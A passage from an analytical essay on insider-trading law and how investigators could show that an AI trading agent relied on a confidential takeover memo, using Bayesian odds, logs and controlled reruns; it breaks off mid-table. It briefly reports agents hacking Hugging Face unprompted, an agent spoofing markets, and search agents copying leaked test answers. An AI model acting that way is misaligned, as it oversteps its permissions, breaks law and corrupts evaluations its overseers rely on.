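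Nelson proposes a nationwide rebuttable presumption of use. She argues that it respects the Supreme Court's view that securities fraud is intentional while keeping much of the practicality of a possession test. She wants the Court to take a case in which the defendant clearly had the secret and had no earlier trading plan. Horwich describes a similar Senate bill from 1987 that would have presumed use from possession. The SEC opposed that provision, and Congress never adopted a definition of insider trading. In criminal cases, a presumption that shifted the burden of persuasion would still face the constitutional objection from *Smith*.

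### Whether Rule 10b5-1 settled the dispute

In a footnote to *Adler*, the court suggested that if the inference proved too weak, the SEC could write a rule that either adopted the possession test or put the burden of persuasion on insiders. Two years later the SEC issued Rule 10b5-1, whose awareness standard is close to the possession test.

The rule did not end the disagreement. As of December 2023, Horwich found no consensus in the decisions since 2000. Some courts in criminal cases had required proof of use, while at least one had applied the awareness standard. In one civil case, the SEC expressly declined to rely on its own rule. Axelrod and Engelmyer add in *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era* that the Eleventh Circuit ignored the rule in 2016 and cited *Adler*, and that the Eighth Circuit required actual use in 2008 without mentioning the rule. The Second Circuit in New York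 has made the aside in *Teicher* binding law. The outcome of a case can therefore depend on where the government brings it.

Horwich goes further and argues that important parts of the rule are invalid. Besides the point about "use or employ", he relies on *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), where the Supreme Court said that a person entrusted with a secret commits the fraud when they use it to trade, not when they learn it. That was a misappropriation case, in which the trader betrays the source of the information, and Horwich thinks the SEC had no power to drop the use requirement from such cases. He also objects that the rule allows only its listed defences, so a trader who could prove non-use in some other way would still be liable. In the 1980s, SEC officials told Congress that "on the basis of" was the language of a use test, which counts against the SEC's position.

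If a court struck down the definition, the law would return to the split between *Teicher*, *Adler* and *Smith*. Donald Langevoort, who wrote a leading treatise on insider trading, expects the rule to survive. He thinks the awareness standard is consistent with earlier decisions and with the requirement of a guilty state of mind, and therefore within the SEC's powers.

Courts are probably more likely to accept Horwich's view now than when he wrote. Back then, they deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute under the *Chevron* doctrine, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. Axelrod and Engelmyer think courts may now be more willing to interpret Section 10(b) themselves and to conclude that it requires use.

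The Larkfield purchase would be a misappropriation case, because the secret belonged to the bidder and the firm had promised to keep it. Horwich's argument is strongest in such cases. But if the bidder makes a tender offer, an offer to buy shares directly from Larkfield's shareholders, a separate SEC rule applies a possession test, and the Supreme Court has upheld that rule. The dispute about use would matter more if the two companies' boards had agreed to a merger instead.

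### An AI analysis as the innocent reason

A use standard gives a suspect a motive to produce an innocent reason for the trade. The lawyers Axelrod and Engelmyer, writing in 2025, imagine a person who learns a secret about a company and then asks an AI system about its shares. The system returns a detailed analysis of public information that supports buying. The person buys the shares and later tells investigators that the analysis was the reason. This explanation might create reasonable doubt under a use standard, though it would hardly help under a possession test. Axelrod and Engelmyer admit that a suspect could have done much the same with Google searches ten years earlier, but AI makes it far easier to put together a coherent case for buying.

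They also connect the idea to the "mosaic" defence, under which an investor may combine scraps of information, some of them nonpublic, as long as no single scrap is material. A suspect could say that AI combined the scraps and that the combination prompted the trade. The defence fails if one of the scraps was the takeover itself, and several well-known defendants, including Rajaratnam, have tried it without success.

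An analysis written after the person learned the secret is weak evidence by itself. The secret may be why they asked about that company at all, in which case it helped cause the trade even if every sentence of the analysis came from public sources. The chat history could help settle this by showing whether the person regularly asked about similar companies, repeated the question until they got the answer they wanted, or hinted at the secret in the prompt. The analysis would be more persuasive if the person had asked for it before learning the secret, or had a habit of following the system's advice even when it was unwelcome.

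The Larkfield agent's page of reasoning has the same weakness, because the agent wrote it after reading the memo.

### Reliance without intent

In the cases so far, the person who knew the secret also decided to trade. When an AI agent decides, either causal reliance or scienter (the guilty state of mind that insider trading requires) can be present without the other.

In *Smith*, proof of use also helped to prove scienter. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that an insider who exploits the secret intends to defraud, whereas one who merely carries out an old plan does not. But proof that an agent used a secret does not show that anyone intended fraud. Repeated runs with and without the memo might show convincingly that it caused the Larkfield purchase, even if nobody at the firm knew that the agent had read it. Somebody can also have a guilty intention when the agent did not rely on the secret. An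 employee might put the memo in the agent's folder hoping that it would buy, when the agent would have bought the same number of shares anyway because of the quarterly results.

Nelson points out that courts disagree about where the question of use belongs. Most treat it as part of scienter, the Second Circuit discusses it under the requirement that fraud be "in connection with" a trade, and others treat it as causation. The choice makes little difference for a human trader but could decide a case involving an agent. If use is a state of mind, a defence lawyer can argue that software has none and so cannot use anything. It seems better to treat use as causation, which investigators can examine in any system that makes decisions, and to ask separately what the people responsible knew and intended.

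That second question may have no satisfactory answer. Peterson and Nolette (2025), in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, describe a small trading firm that tells its agent to maximise returns and obey securities law. Without the firm's knowledge, the agent's training material includes a legal code from before Congress explicitly banned spoofing (placing orders to move the price while intending to cancel them). The agent concludes that spoofing is legal and does it on a large scale. No human knowingly broke the law. At worst someone was negligent, which is not enough for a conviction. The company is also hard to prosecute, because corporate criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees.

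Peterson and Nolette discuss several ways to fill the gap. Prosecutors could turn to civil claims, some of which require only negligence. Legislatures could lower or remove the required state of mind for certain crimes. US food and drug law already holds responsible corporate officers strictly liable for some minor offences, and legislatures could extend that approach to AI agents. They also expect juries' ideas of acting "knowingly" to change slowly as agents become familiar.

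The first suggestion would not help much with insider trading under Rule 10b-5, because the Supreme Court requires scienter in the SEC's civil cases too. A negligence claim would need another basis, such as a firm's duty to maintain policies against the misuse of secrets.

In 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face without any human instructing them to. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall asks how regulators would respond to a similar incident in the markets, and whether anything could substitute for scienter when no person is behind a financial crime.

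EU law may already contain a partial substitute. In the Spector case, the Court of Justice held that regulators can presume intent once they have established the other elements of insider dealing. But the court had human insiders in mind, who normally understand what they know and what they are doing. Its reasoning is harder to apply to a firm whose staff did not know that its agent had seen the memo.

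Alternatively, the law could drop the requirement of intent for agents but keep the requirement of use. An operator would then be liable if its agent's trade relied on a secret, whatever anyone at the firm had intended. This has some appeal because investigators can test an agent's reliance by experiment, which they cannot do with a human state of mind. The rule would be harsh on a careful firm whose agent received a planted memo, so it would probably need a defence for operators who had taken reasonable precautions.

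### What each rule would require for an agent

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it may well be for the Larkfield purchase. The table shows how each rule applies to that purchase, assuming that the memo was material and that the firm had a duty not to trade on it. The last row shows an additional requirement in US cases under Rule 10b-5.

| Rule | What someone must show | Who must show it | Result if the evidence on that point is evenly balanced |
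|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness standard (Rule 10b5-1) | The memo was in the agent's context before it bought | The SEC or the prosecutor; the firm must prove any listed defence | The SEC or prosecutor loses, but doubt about use alone does not help the firm |
| Use with a strong inference (*Adler*) | The memo affected whether, when or at what price the agent bought | The SEC, which can rely on exposure plus the purchase; the firm can answer with evidence of non-use | The SEC loses |
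| Use in a criminal case (*Smith*) | The memo was a significant factor in the purchase | The prosecutor, beyond reasonable doubt | Acquittal |
| EU presumption (Spector and the Market Abuse Regulation) | The agent had the memo and then bought, or changed or cancelled an order; after that, that it did not use the memo | The regulator shows exposure and action; the firm shows non-use | The firm probably loses if the doubt is about use |
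| Scienter | A person at the firm intended to deceive or, in most courts, was reckless | The SEC or the prosecutor | The SEC or prosecutor loses, even if the agent clearly relied on the memo |

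## Inferring reliance from timing, patterns and records

Regulators can't directly observe whether a trader used a secret, so they infer it from the trader's conduct. They try to show that the trade would be surprising if the trader had ignored the secret but expected if the trader had used it. Under *Adler*, showing that the trader was exposed to the secret and then traded is enough to raise an inference of use in a civil case, but a regulator who expects the trader to offer an innocent reason will want more evidence.

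### Signs that a trader used a secret

Investigators usually start with the delay between learning confidential information and trading. A purchase a few minutes after a confidential email looks more suspicious than one three months later, when the trader may have found other reasons to buy. The gap between the trade and the announcement also matters. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Insider Trading & Disclosure Updates* recounts that, according to the SEC, former Lumentum executive Andre Wong bought shares in NeoPhotonics one week before the announcement that Lumentum would acquire it.

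The Ninth Circuit noted in *Smith* that a trade also looks suspicious if it is unusually large or otherwise departs from the trader's habits. Short-term options are a common warning sign because they expire worthless unless the price moves soon, so they mostly suit someone who expects news. Trading ahead of several announcements is harder to attribute to luck than trading ahead of one. A false explanation is also suspicious. If a trader says that an analyst's report prompted a purchase made the day before the report came out, the jury may suspect that the trader had another reason.

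Profit is weaker evidence that a trader used inside information than it seems, because it mainly shows that the information was valuable. Anyone who buys the target's shares before a takeover announcement usually makes money, whatever their reasons. Investigators also tend to look at trades that turned out well, so nearly every suspect has made a profit.

### Balli and the Consolidated Audit Trail

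On November 12, 2026, the SEC and federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged Chetram Balli, who had worked at the New York law firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore since 1989. Balli was a document processing specialist who produced legal documents for the firm's lawyers and, according to *Han såg miljardaffärerna först* (Colliander, 2026), submitted clients' filings through the SEC's electronic system. Prosecutors allege that he traded ahead of at least five of the firm's deals, including Paramount Skydance's $110 billion acquisition of Warner Bros. Discovery, and made more than $70,000 (Robert, 2026, *Former Cravath employee charged with insider trading*). The SEC's complaint instead alleges at least eight occasions between May 2025 and October 2026, and about $55,000 in profits. Five days after the charges, Balli was considering a plea deal, according to Robert's follow-up, *Former Cravath employee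 considers plea deal after insider trading charges*.

According to Basis Desk's *SEC Charges Law Firm Worker in $55,000 Insider Case* (2026), which summarises the agency's release, the SEC found the trades by analysing the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades in US shares and options. The SEC's release *Justin Chen; Jun Zhen* gives a similar account of how an earlier case began. In another case, against a lawyer named Costa, the SEC credited its Analysis and Detection Center, which uses data tools to find suspicious trading patterns. The agency does not explain how it picks out a pattern, and AiSeek's *SEC charges Chetram Balli with insider trading* (2026) notes that the facts released about Balli do not include the analytical method.

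A hypothetical example shows why repetition is persuasive. Suppose someone makes 100 trades, and each has a 1% chance of falling shortly before a deal handled by a particular law firm. On average, one trade would do so by chance. If the trades are independent, the chance of eight or more doing so is about 1 in 120,000.

That probability is not the chance that the trader is innocent, because if the SEC searched ten million accounts with similar habits, about 80 would show eight or more coincidences by luck alone. The pattern is incriminating because the trader also had access to the firm's documents. Only a few thousand people might have that access, and we would expect almost none of them to show the pattern by chance. Evidence of access has to come from the employer's records, because the trading data shows only orders, not what anyone had read.

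The SEC may soon change how it collects the trading data. In August 2026 its chairman, Paul Atkins, wrote that the agency was considering scrapping the audit trail in its current form and overseeing trading across US exchanges directly (Law360, *SEC's Atkins Floats Takeover Of Key Market Surveillance Tool*).

### Panuwat's options

Timing mattered more in the case of Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation. According to the SEC's 2021 complaint, within minutes of learning in August 2016 that Pfizer was about to buy Medivation, he bought short-term call options in Incyte, another drug company. Call options gain value when the share price rises, and Incyte's rose about 8% when the Medivation deal became public. This was the SEC's first case of shadow trading, which is trading in one company on a secret about another.

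A jury found Panuwat liable in April 2024. In September the judge refused him a new trial and fined him three times his profits (Patterson Belknap), or about $321,000 (Law360 timeline, *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat*). The judge reasoned that Medivation and Incyte belonged to the same niche of the drug market, so a secret about Medivation was material to Incyte. If the Ninth Circuit agrees, it will be the first federal appeals court to accept the shadow-trading theory (The Regulatory Review, *Ninth Circuit to Consider "Shadow" Theory of Insider Trading*).

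The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on June 11, 2026. Most of Akin Gump's account of the hearing, *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026), concerns whether Panuwat owed Medivation a duty not to trade in Incyte. Medivation's policy barred employees with inside information from trading in "another publicly traded company", followed by a list that included competitors. Panuwat argues that the list is complete and that Incyte, which made different drugs for different cancers, falls outside it. The trial judge read the list as examples. Judge VanDyke called the SEC's reading a "stretch", while Judge Nguyen doubted several of Panuwat's arguments. Akin Gump thinks Panuwat could at most win a new trial. The court had not ruled by June 17, and Law360's timeline lists nothing after the hearing.

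None of the questions Akin Gump reports was about whether the news from Pfizer prompted the purchase. Options bought within minutes of such news are hard to explain in any other way. But the case also shows that inferring use settles little by itself, because Panuwat could have used the secret and still won if he had no duty to avoid trading in Incyte.

Shadow trading also makes suspicious patterns harder to find. The Larkfield agent might read the takeover memo and then buy shares in a rival pump maker, expecting the news to raise share prices across the industry. An investigator who checked only for trades in Larkfield would miss the purchase.

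### What the patterns show across many traders

Academic studies can look for the same signs in thousands of trades. In *Gaming the System*, Larcker, Lynch and colleagues (2021) examined the written trading plans that protect executives under Rule 10b5-1 and identified three warning signs: a short wait between signing the plan and the first trade, a plan that covers only one trade, and trading that starts before the company reports its results for the quarter in which the executive signed. Share prices tended to do badly after sales with these features. In 2022 the SEC added waiting periods aimed at the first and third signs.

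Mehta, Reeb and Zhao (2021) studied shadow trading using statistical measures of informed trading, meaning trading by people who seem to know something the market does not. They found more informed trading in the shares of a company's competitors and business partners before the company released important news. This suggests that Panuwat's case was not an isolated one, although the measures do not identify the traders or what they knew.

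Both results are about averages. They give good reason to investigate an executive whose plan covers a single sale next week, but many executives sign such plans because they need the money. To judge one trade, an investigator has to compare how likely it was with and without the secret.

### Working out the odds for Larkfield

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine the evidence. It starts with the prior odds, which are the odds that the agent used the memo, as judged before looking at the trade itself. It then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the trade would be in each case:

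posterior odds = prior odds × (probability of the trade if the agent used the memo ÷ probability if it did not)

Suppose the investigator puts the prior odds that the agent used the memo at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. An order as large as this one has a probability of 0.5 if the agent used the memo and 0.04 if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.04, or 12.5, so the posterior odds are 12.5 to 4, a probability of about 76%.

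Now suppose a newspaper had printed a rumour that morning of a bid for Larkfield. The agent is allowed to use the newspaper, so it has a permitted reason to buy heavily, and the probability of the order if it did not use the memo rises from 0.04 to 0.25. The likelihood ratio falls to 2, the posterior odds become 2 to 4, and the probability of use is only about 33%. The rumour might also make a large order more likely if the agent did use the memo. Raising that probability from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the probability of use to about 38%, a small change compared with the earlier fall.

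The result also depends on the prior. Odds of 1 to 4 that the agent relied on the memo may be too low, because irrelevant passages easily swayed the models that Zheng and colleagues tested. But the agent had instructions not to use the memo, which probably made reliance a little less likely. The table shows the result if the investigator starts from even odds instead.

| Situation | Prior odds of use | Likelihood ratio | Probability of use after seeing the trade |
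|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No rumour | 1 to 4 | 12.5 | 76% |
| Public rumour that day | 1 to 4 | 2 | 33% |
| No rumour | 1 to 1 | 12.5 | 93% |
| Public rumour that day | 1 to 1 | 2 | 67% |

Without the rumour, both investigators would think it more likely than not that the information was used. With the rumour, they would disagree, and they could not settle the disagreement by examining the trade itself. In a civil case, the SEC generally has to show that its claim is more likely true than not, so the choice of prior could decide the outcome. A probability of 76% would be well short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

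The investigator could estimate the 0.04 from the agent's records by checking how often it placed an order this large after reading similar results and similar analysts' notes. If it did so in 8 decisions out of 200, the rate is 4%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 8%. Over that range, the 76% would vary from about 61% to 86%. The 0.5 is harder to estimate from the records, because the agent has probably never used a takeover memo before, or at least nobody knows that it has.

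Multiplying in a separate likelihood ratio for each warning sign would also be a mistake, because several signs can have the same innocent cause. For example, an agent that really liked the quarterly results of an unfamiliar company might place a large order before the price jumped, which would produce three warning signs at once.

### Which signs carry over to agents

A short delay is much weaker evidence of reliance for an agent than it was for Panuwat. The Larkfield agent would probably have taken about nine minutes to place its order even if its search had returned only the results and the analysts' notes. The delay is about equally likely whether or not the agent used the forbidden information, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1 and it barely changes the odds.

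The sequence of events within the session can be more informative. If the agent had drafted an order for 5,000 shares, then opened the memo and raised the order to 20,000, the change would need an explanation. In the constructed case, all four documents arrived together, so the log can't be used to make this comparison.

An investigator gains most from the record of an agent's past behaviour. An agent's log can include every decision not to buy and everything the agent had read at the time, whereas a person's brokerage account shows what they bought but rarely which shares they considered and rejected. The log may also cover hundreds of decisions a week, while a private investor might make twenty trades a year.

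This baseline is useful only if the earlier decisions came from the same version of the model, with the same instructions, in roughly similar markets. Also, if the agent has had access to the deal team's folder for months, some of the apparently normal purchases in the baseline may have been based on other misfiled memos, which would make the Larkfield order look more ordinary than it should.

Repetition can help here, as it did with Balli. Suppose that, over a year, the agent considered 20 companies with a misfiled memo in the folder and bought 12 of them (60%), but bought only 30 of the 200 companies without one (15%). That difference is very unlikely to be luck. But the companies with memos were takeover targets, and bidders often look for cheap, well-run businesses, which an agent that read only public accounts would also favor. This could explain part of the gap, and conceivably all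 of it. Comparing only companies with similar prices and results would reduce the problem, but it would miss anything that bidders can see and the investigator did not think to measure.

Motive is mostly irrelevant, since an agent has no debts or personal purchases to fund. A false explanation is also hard to interpret. A person who lies about a trade usually knows the real reason for it, but it is unclear whether a model can identify the real reason for its decision.

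### What a log has to record

All of this assumes that the log contains the right facts. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) states that a log can settle a question such as whether an information barrier held only if it labels events with legally relevant categories, which Janssen calls typing, and records the relation between events that the question depends on. For an information barrier, that relation is derivation, meaning that one item was produced from another.

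His example involves two agents in the same organisation. Agent A is allowed to read a deal room full of MNPI, and Agent B is allowed to send messages to a trading desk. The barrier fails only if something derived from what A read ends up in a message that B sends. An ordinary log might show that A opened a file at 10:00, that B sent a message at 10:20, and that both actions were permitted. The timing may arouse suspicion, but the same entries would appear whether or not any information had passed between the agents.

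With both labels and a derivation link, an investigator can in principle determine from the log whether the message to the trading desk drew on a confidential file. The labels identify the file as confidential and the recipient as a trading desk, but only the derivation link shows that the message drew on the file. Making the log tamper-proof does not supply a missing label or link, because it only ensures that existing entries have not been changed.

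Janssen claims that the condition is necessary but not sufficient, since a log can meet it and still be incomplete or wrongly labelled. The claim applies only to yes-or-no findings about particular events, not to questions about overall fairness, such as whether a lender's agent discriminates. He plans to test it with three panels of experts. The first would get a plain log, the second a log with derivation links, and the third a log with links and legal labels. If the first panel answered questions about relations as well as the third, he would accept that the condition was false or trivial for that setting. The July report gives no results, but the argument seems right for the deal-room example because it follows almost directly from what the plain log leaves out.

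The most important limit, which Janssen admits, is that his condition applies only to information that moves through places where software can record it. It does not cover what happens inside a model, summaries that don't record their sources, or a person who reads something on one screen and types it into another, unless somebody has found a way to monitor those steps.

This makes the Larkfield case harder than the deal room. One agent both read the memo and placed the order, so the step that matters happened inside the model. The firm could have its software mark everything the agent wrote after reading the memo as derived from it. That would mark the order, but also an order for shares in a shoe company that the agent placed the same afternoon, so the mark would show little more than exposure to the memo. If the software instead marked only text that repeats or cites the memo, it would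 miss a purchase that the memo prompted without the agent mentioning it. Janssen notes a stricter definition of an intact barrier, called noninterference, which requires that the confidential material make no difference to what comes out on the other side. Checking this requires comparing different runs, so a plain log of a single run cannot show whether the definition was met.

Derivation records are more useful when several agents share the work. If a subagent read the memo and passed on only a recommendation to buy, a record of the recommendation's sources would lead the investigator back to the memo.

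### Forecasts that depend on remembered outcomes

People who test AI models face a similar problem with answers that a model is not supposed to have. Unlike securities regulators, they can compare thousands of decisions with known outcomes and see whether the model does better where it had more access to the answer.

Researchers often measure a model's forecasting skill by giving it old news about a company and asking how the share price moved next. The model's training data may have included the outcome. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) developed a test for this in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*. No log shows what a model has memorized, so they first had to measure exposure. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a company's name, its ticker and a date, but no news, and asked whether the share price went up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". Their recall score is the probability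 the model gave to "up" plus the probability it gave to "down", so a score near 1 means the model responds as though the outcome was in its training data.

In July 2020, Kodak announced a large government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose as much as 318% the next day. When asked only about Kodak and that date, the model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. A correct forecast after seeing the original headline would therefore have been very little evidence of the model's forecasting skill.

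The test then checks whether forecasts are better where recall is higher. In simplified form, it fits this equation to many pairs of companies and dates:

outcome = a + b × forecast + c × recall + d × (forecast × recall)

If d is positive, the forecast predicts the outcome better when the model recalls more, which Gao and colleagues take as a sign that remembered outcomes have leaked into the forecasts. For news headlines, they found a clearly positive d. A forecast one step more favourable was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher on average, and a one-standard-deviation increase in recall raised that difference by 0.067 points, or about a third. When the model used transcripts of companies' calls with investors to predict their capital spending, the same increase in recall strengthened the forecast by about 12%, though this result was only just statistically significant.

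Recall scores fell almost to zero for dates after the model's training data ended in December 2023, as they should if the scores measure memory. The extra accuracy linked to recall also disappeared for those dates.

A positive d could also arise because the days a model remembers are often days with dramatic news, and dramatic headlines may be easier to interpret correctly even without recall. The later dates are weaker evidence against this explanation than they seem, because recall was close to zero for nearly all of them. With so little variation in recall, the test would have trouble finding a link even if one existed for another reason. The proof that a positive d indicates contamination also depends on certain statistical conditions. Overall, the evidence for contamination is good, because the model could predict returns from recall alone, without any headline, and only on dates where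 its recall score was high.

The test gives one overall result for a model on a task, so it cannot identify which individual forecasts are contaminated. A forecast with a high recall score might still have come from a sensible reading of the headline.

### Search agents that find the answers

A search agent can come across the answers to a test while taking it, because many test questions are on the public web. This is closer to the Larkfield case, since the forbidden information enters the agent's context at a known moment. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. They used six sets of medical questions and mostly tested an open agent called Tongyi Deep Research, whose every step they could read.

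Wang and colleagues graded exposure by severity. In the mildest grade, the search results included addresses that seemed to belong to the test or to an exam website. In the next, the agent opened a page with the text of the question or its close context, but no answer. In the worst, the page gave both the question and the correct answer. They used another model to detect these pages. Compared with human judgements on one set of questions, the model found 83% of the pages with answers and had no false positives.

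The agent often wrote down a provisional answer as it worked, which made it possible to compare its accuracy at the step where it found the correct answer with its accuracy one step later. The last column gives the hazard ratio, which is how many times more likely the agent became, at each later step, to reach its first correct answer.

| Question set | Times the agent found an answer | Correct at that step | Correct one step later | Hazard ratio |
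|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MedQA | 39 | 8% | 90% | 4.2 |
| MMLU (medical) | 56 | 18% | 82% | 2.2 |
| MedMCQA | 769 | 19% | 79% | 2.3 |
| MedXpertQA | 25 | 8% | 48% | 2.5 |
| HLE (149 questions) | 5 | 20% | 100% | 8.9 |
| Medbullets | 10 | 0% | 80% | 2.2 |

The jumps are somewhat exaggerated, because a step with no provisional answer counted as wrong, and an agent is more likely to give an answer as it nears the end. But this would also affect the other grades of exposure, where the results look quite different. After the agent found only the text of a MedQA question, its accuracy rose from 5% to 23%. After it only saw a suspicious address, its accuracy fell from 48% to 31%. The sudden improvement came when the agent found the actual answer, which is hard to explain unless the agent used what it found.

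Correlation can mislead for the milder grades. On five of the six sets, agents were less likely to reach the right answer when they had seen a suspicious address. Seeing the address is unlikely to have made them worse at answering medical questions. More plausibly, agents search longer on hard questions and so come across more suspicious addresses. Wang and colleagues also compared final scores on questions with and without leaks, which assumes that the two groups are equally difficult. That assumption is doubtful. Questions with leaks may be harder, for the reason above, or easier, because the model may have already seen widely copied questions in training.

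Agents were exposed to leaked answers far more often than they benefited from them. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It got 99 of the 100 right with web search and 97 without, so it would probably have answered most of those 60 correctly anyway. It may still have copied some of the answers, but we can't tell which from the scores. Across all six sets, Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks raised the agents' scores by at most about 4%.

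One detail in the study suggests that errors matching a source are better evidence of reliance than correct answers. Websites sometimes list the options of a multiple-choice question in a different order. When the agent found a website that gave the answer as "C", it would at first choose C, even though the correct option had a different letter in its own version. It usually noticed a step or two later. The agent could have known a right answer without copying it, but it is unlikely to have chosen the website's wrong letter without seeing the website.

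An investigator could look for something similar in the Larkfield log. Good results and a favourable analyst could explain a large purchase. It would be much harder to explain from public documents an instruction to sell at just under the planned offer price, or on the day after the planned announcement. It would be harder still if the memo had the wrong date and the agent planned around it. In the earlier calculation, such details are very improbable unless the agent used the memo, so even one could outweigh a low prior. Their absence is much weaker evidence, because an agent can buy 20,000 shares because of a memo without repeating anything in it.

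## Removing the information and running the agent again

Even if the log contains no such detail, an investigator can repeat the decision without the information by running the agent again with one document changed, provided the firm still has the model and the records. No court can do this with a person. To test Harvey Pegram's decision the same way, it would have had to send him back to September 1989, keep him out of the board meeting and see whether he still sold his shares.

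The investigator restores the agent to its state before the decision, replaces the memo with control text of similar length, and lets the agent continue until it buys or finishes without buying. The investigator repeats this many times, does the same number of runs with the real memo, and compares the two purchase rates.

### Restoring the agent's state

The first step can be very strict. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether one model can rescue another's failed run by changing a single action, using agents that do office work for a simulated online shop. Before any change, the software repeats every recorded action and checks that each tool result matches the original byte for byte. In the Larkfield case, the firm would have to supply the share price and documents from the day of the purchase and send any new orders to a simulated broker. New searches would also need to run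 on that day's data, because a search today would find news of the bid.

The runs with the real memo are necessary because the original purchase may have been a fluke. Canale and Soulis restarted 143 recorded runs five times each without changing any action. For 40 of them, the agent failed to repeat its original success or failure at least four times out of five. They therefore compare each repair with fresh runs of the agent's original action, which they call a placebo, rather than with the logged run.

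It also matters where the rerun starts. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, had a small search agent answer questions that take several searches, then deleted one document at a time and replayed the rest of the run. One question was about the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. An early document gave only the governor's name, but the agent needed that name for its next search. About 36% of the documents the agent read were like this. Deleting one made the run worse, even though it did not help a model that saw only that document and the question. They ran each deletion only once, with the temperature at zero, so chance probably accounts for some of these cases. Still, an investigator who removed the memo just before the Larkfield order would miss any effect it had through the searches and notes it prompted.

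Starting the rerun too early causes a different problem. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) warns that when a whole task is rerun, later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change under test, so its method keeps everything before the decision fixed and edits only what the model sees at that point. Runs can also diverge quickly after the decision. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers removed a web-browsing agent's original choice from the list of options and had it choose again. At the next step, the original and altered runs picked the same action only 28% of the time. Comparing how often the agent ends up buying therefore makes more sense than matching two runs step by step.

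For Larkfield, the best starting point is the moment when the search returned the four documents. Starting there keeps the agent's decision to look at Larkfield fixed. If a revealing file name had prompted that search, the experiment would not detect the file name's influence, and the investigator would need a second experiment that started earlier.

### Deleting, replacing or reversing the memo

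Deleting the memo is the simplest change and the closest to the but-for test. But deletion also shortens the context and leaves three search results instead of four, and either change could affect the agent. The investigator could avoid both by replacing the memo with control text, such as a memo of the same length and layout about the department's move to a new office.

An agent told not to use confidential deal material might become more cautious when it sees the word "confidential" at the top of the memo. If the control text keeps that label, the comparison isolates the effect of the takeover news. If the control drops the label too, the comparison measures the effect of the whole document, including any caution the label caused. The but-for test concerns the whole document, so the unlabelled control fits it better.

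A third option is to reverse the content, for example with a memo in which the bidder drops the plan because of problems in Larkfield's accounts. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) used reversal systematically in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. They gave models from five families a choice between two options, such as which of two groups of people to save. Each model answered with no cue, with a cue favouring one option, and with the same cue favouring the other. Most cues were a single sentence, such as a user's stated preference. They also repeated the version without a cue to see how much the rate of choosing each option varied by chance.

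| Set of choices | Average shift caused by a cue (points) | Average shift on repeating the version without a cue (points) | Share of significant effects that went against the cue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Which group to save | 15.0 | 1.1 | 17.7% |
| BBQ (questions involving social stereotypes) | 17.7 | 1.7 | 10.5% |
| DailyDilemmas (everyday moral choices) | 12.3 | 2.5 | 0.2% |

Reversing the content of a text can show whether a model follows that content or only reacts to the text's presence. Without reasoning, GPT-5.2 chose to save the old over the young 42% of the time. This rate fell to 11% when the user preferred to save the young, but it also fell, to 26%, when the user preferred to save the old. The first drop alone therefore doesn't show that the model was following the user's preference.

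Blandfort and colleagues also tested irrelevant sentences, such as one about which group listens to more jazz. For most of the models in this test, relevant cues had at least twice the effect of irrelevant ones, but Llama 3.3 70B without reasoning responded strongly to both. Even an incorrect sum at the end of the prompt made GPT-5.2 about 11 points less likely to save the poor over the rich. No control text is certain to be neutral, so an investigator should try several. If the agent buys at about the same rate with each of them, the choice of control text probably does not matter much.

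The reversed memo is a useful check, but using it as the main comparison would be a mistake, because an agent that has just read about accounting problems may buy less often than one that has read nothing unusual. The difference in how often the agent buys after the favourable and unfavourable memos would then exaggerate the effect of the real memo.

The reruns also need the same reasoning settings as the original run. In the audits, reasoning more than tripled the effect of worked examples on two of the three sets of choices, but weakened the effect of appeals to emotion and to the user's preference when the choice was which group to save.

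### The Larkfield reruns

Suppose the investigator runs the agent 200 times with the memo and 200 times with control text. It buys Larkfield shares in 124 runs with the memo (62%) and 70 runs with control text (35%). The difference is 27 percentage points. Its standard error is

√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 200 + 0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.048

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 18 to 36 points. If the memo had no effect, a difference this large in either direction would occur less than once in ten million such experiments. The memo clearly makes this agent more likely to buy in this situation.

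Smaller effects take many more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the usual 5% significance level, when both rates are near p, the investigator needs roughly

runs per condition = 7.84 × 2p(1 − p) ÷ d²

Near 50%, detecting a 27-point effect takes only about 54 runs per condition, but detecting a 5-point effect takes about 1,570. At nine minutes a run, that would be around 470 hours of agent time across both conditions, although many runs can take place at once. With 200 runs per condition, the experiment would reliably detect only effects of about 14 points or more, so a firm that found no significant difference could not conclude that its agent had ignored the memo.

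### From the average effect to the original purchase

The but-for test concerns the one purchase that took place. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines the probability of necessity as the probability that an event would not have occurred without a particular cause, given that both occurred. For Larkfield, this is the probability that the agent would not have bought if it had read control text instead of the memo, given that it read the memo and bought.

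If we could fix the random draws of a run and see what the agent does with each text, every run would belong to one of four groups. The table shows two ways of dividing the runs among these groups, both of which fit the results exactly.

| What the agent would do | Share of runs if the memo never deters a purchase | Share of runs if the memo deters as many purchases as possible |
|---|---:|---:|
| Buy with either text | 35% | 0% |
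| Buy only with the memo | 27% | 62% |
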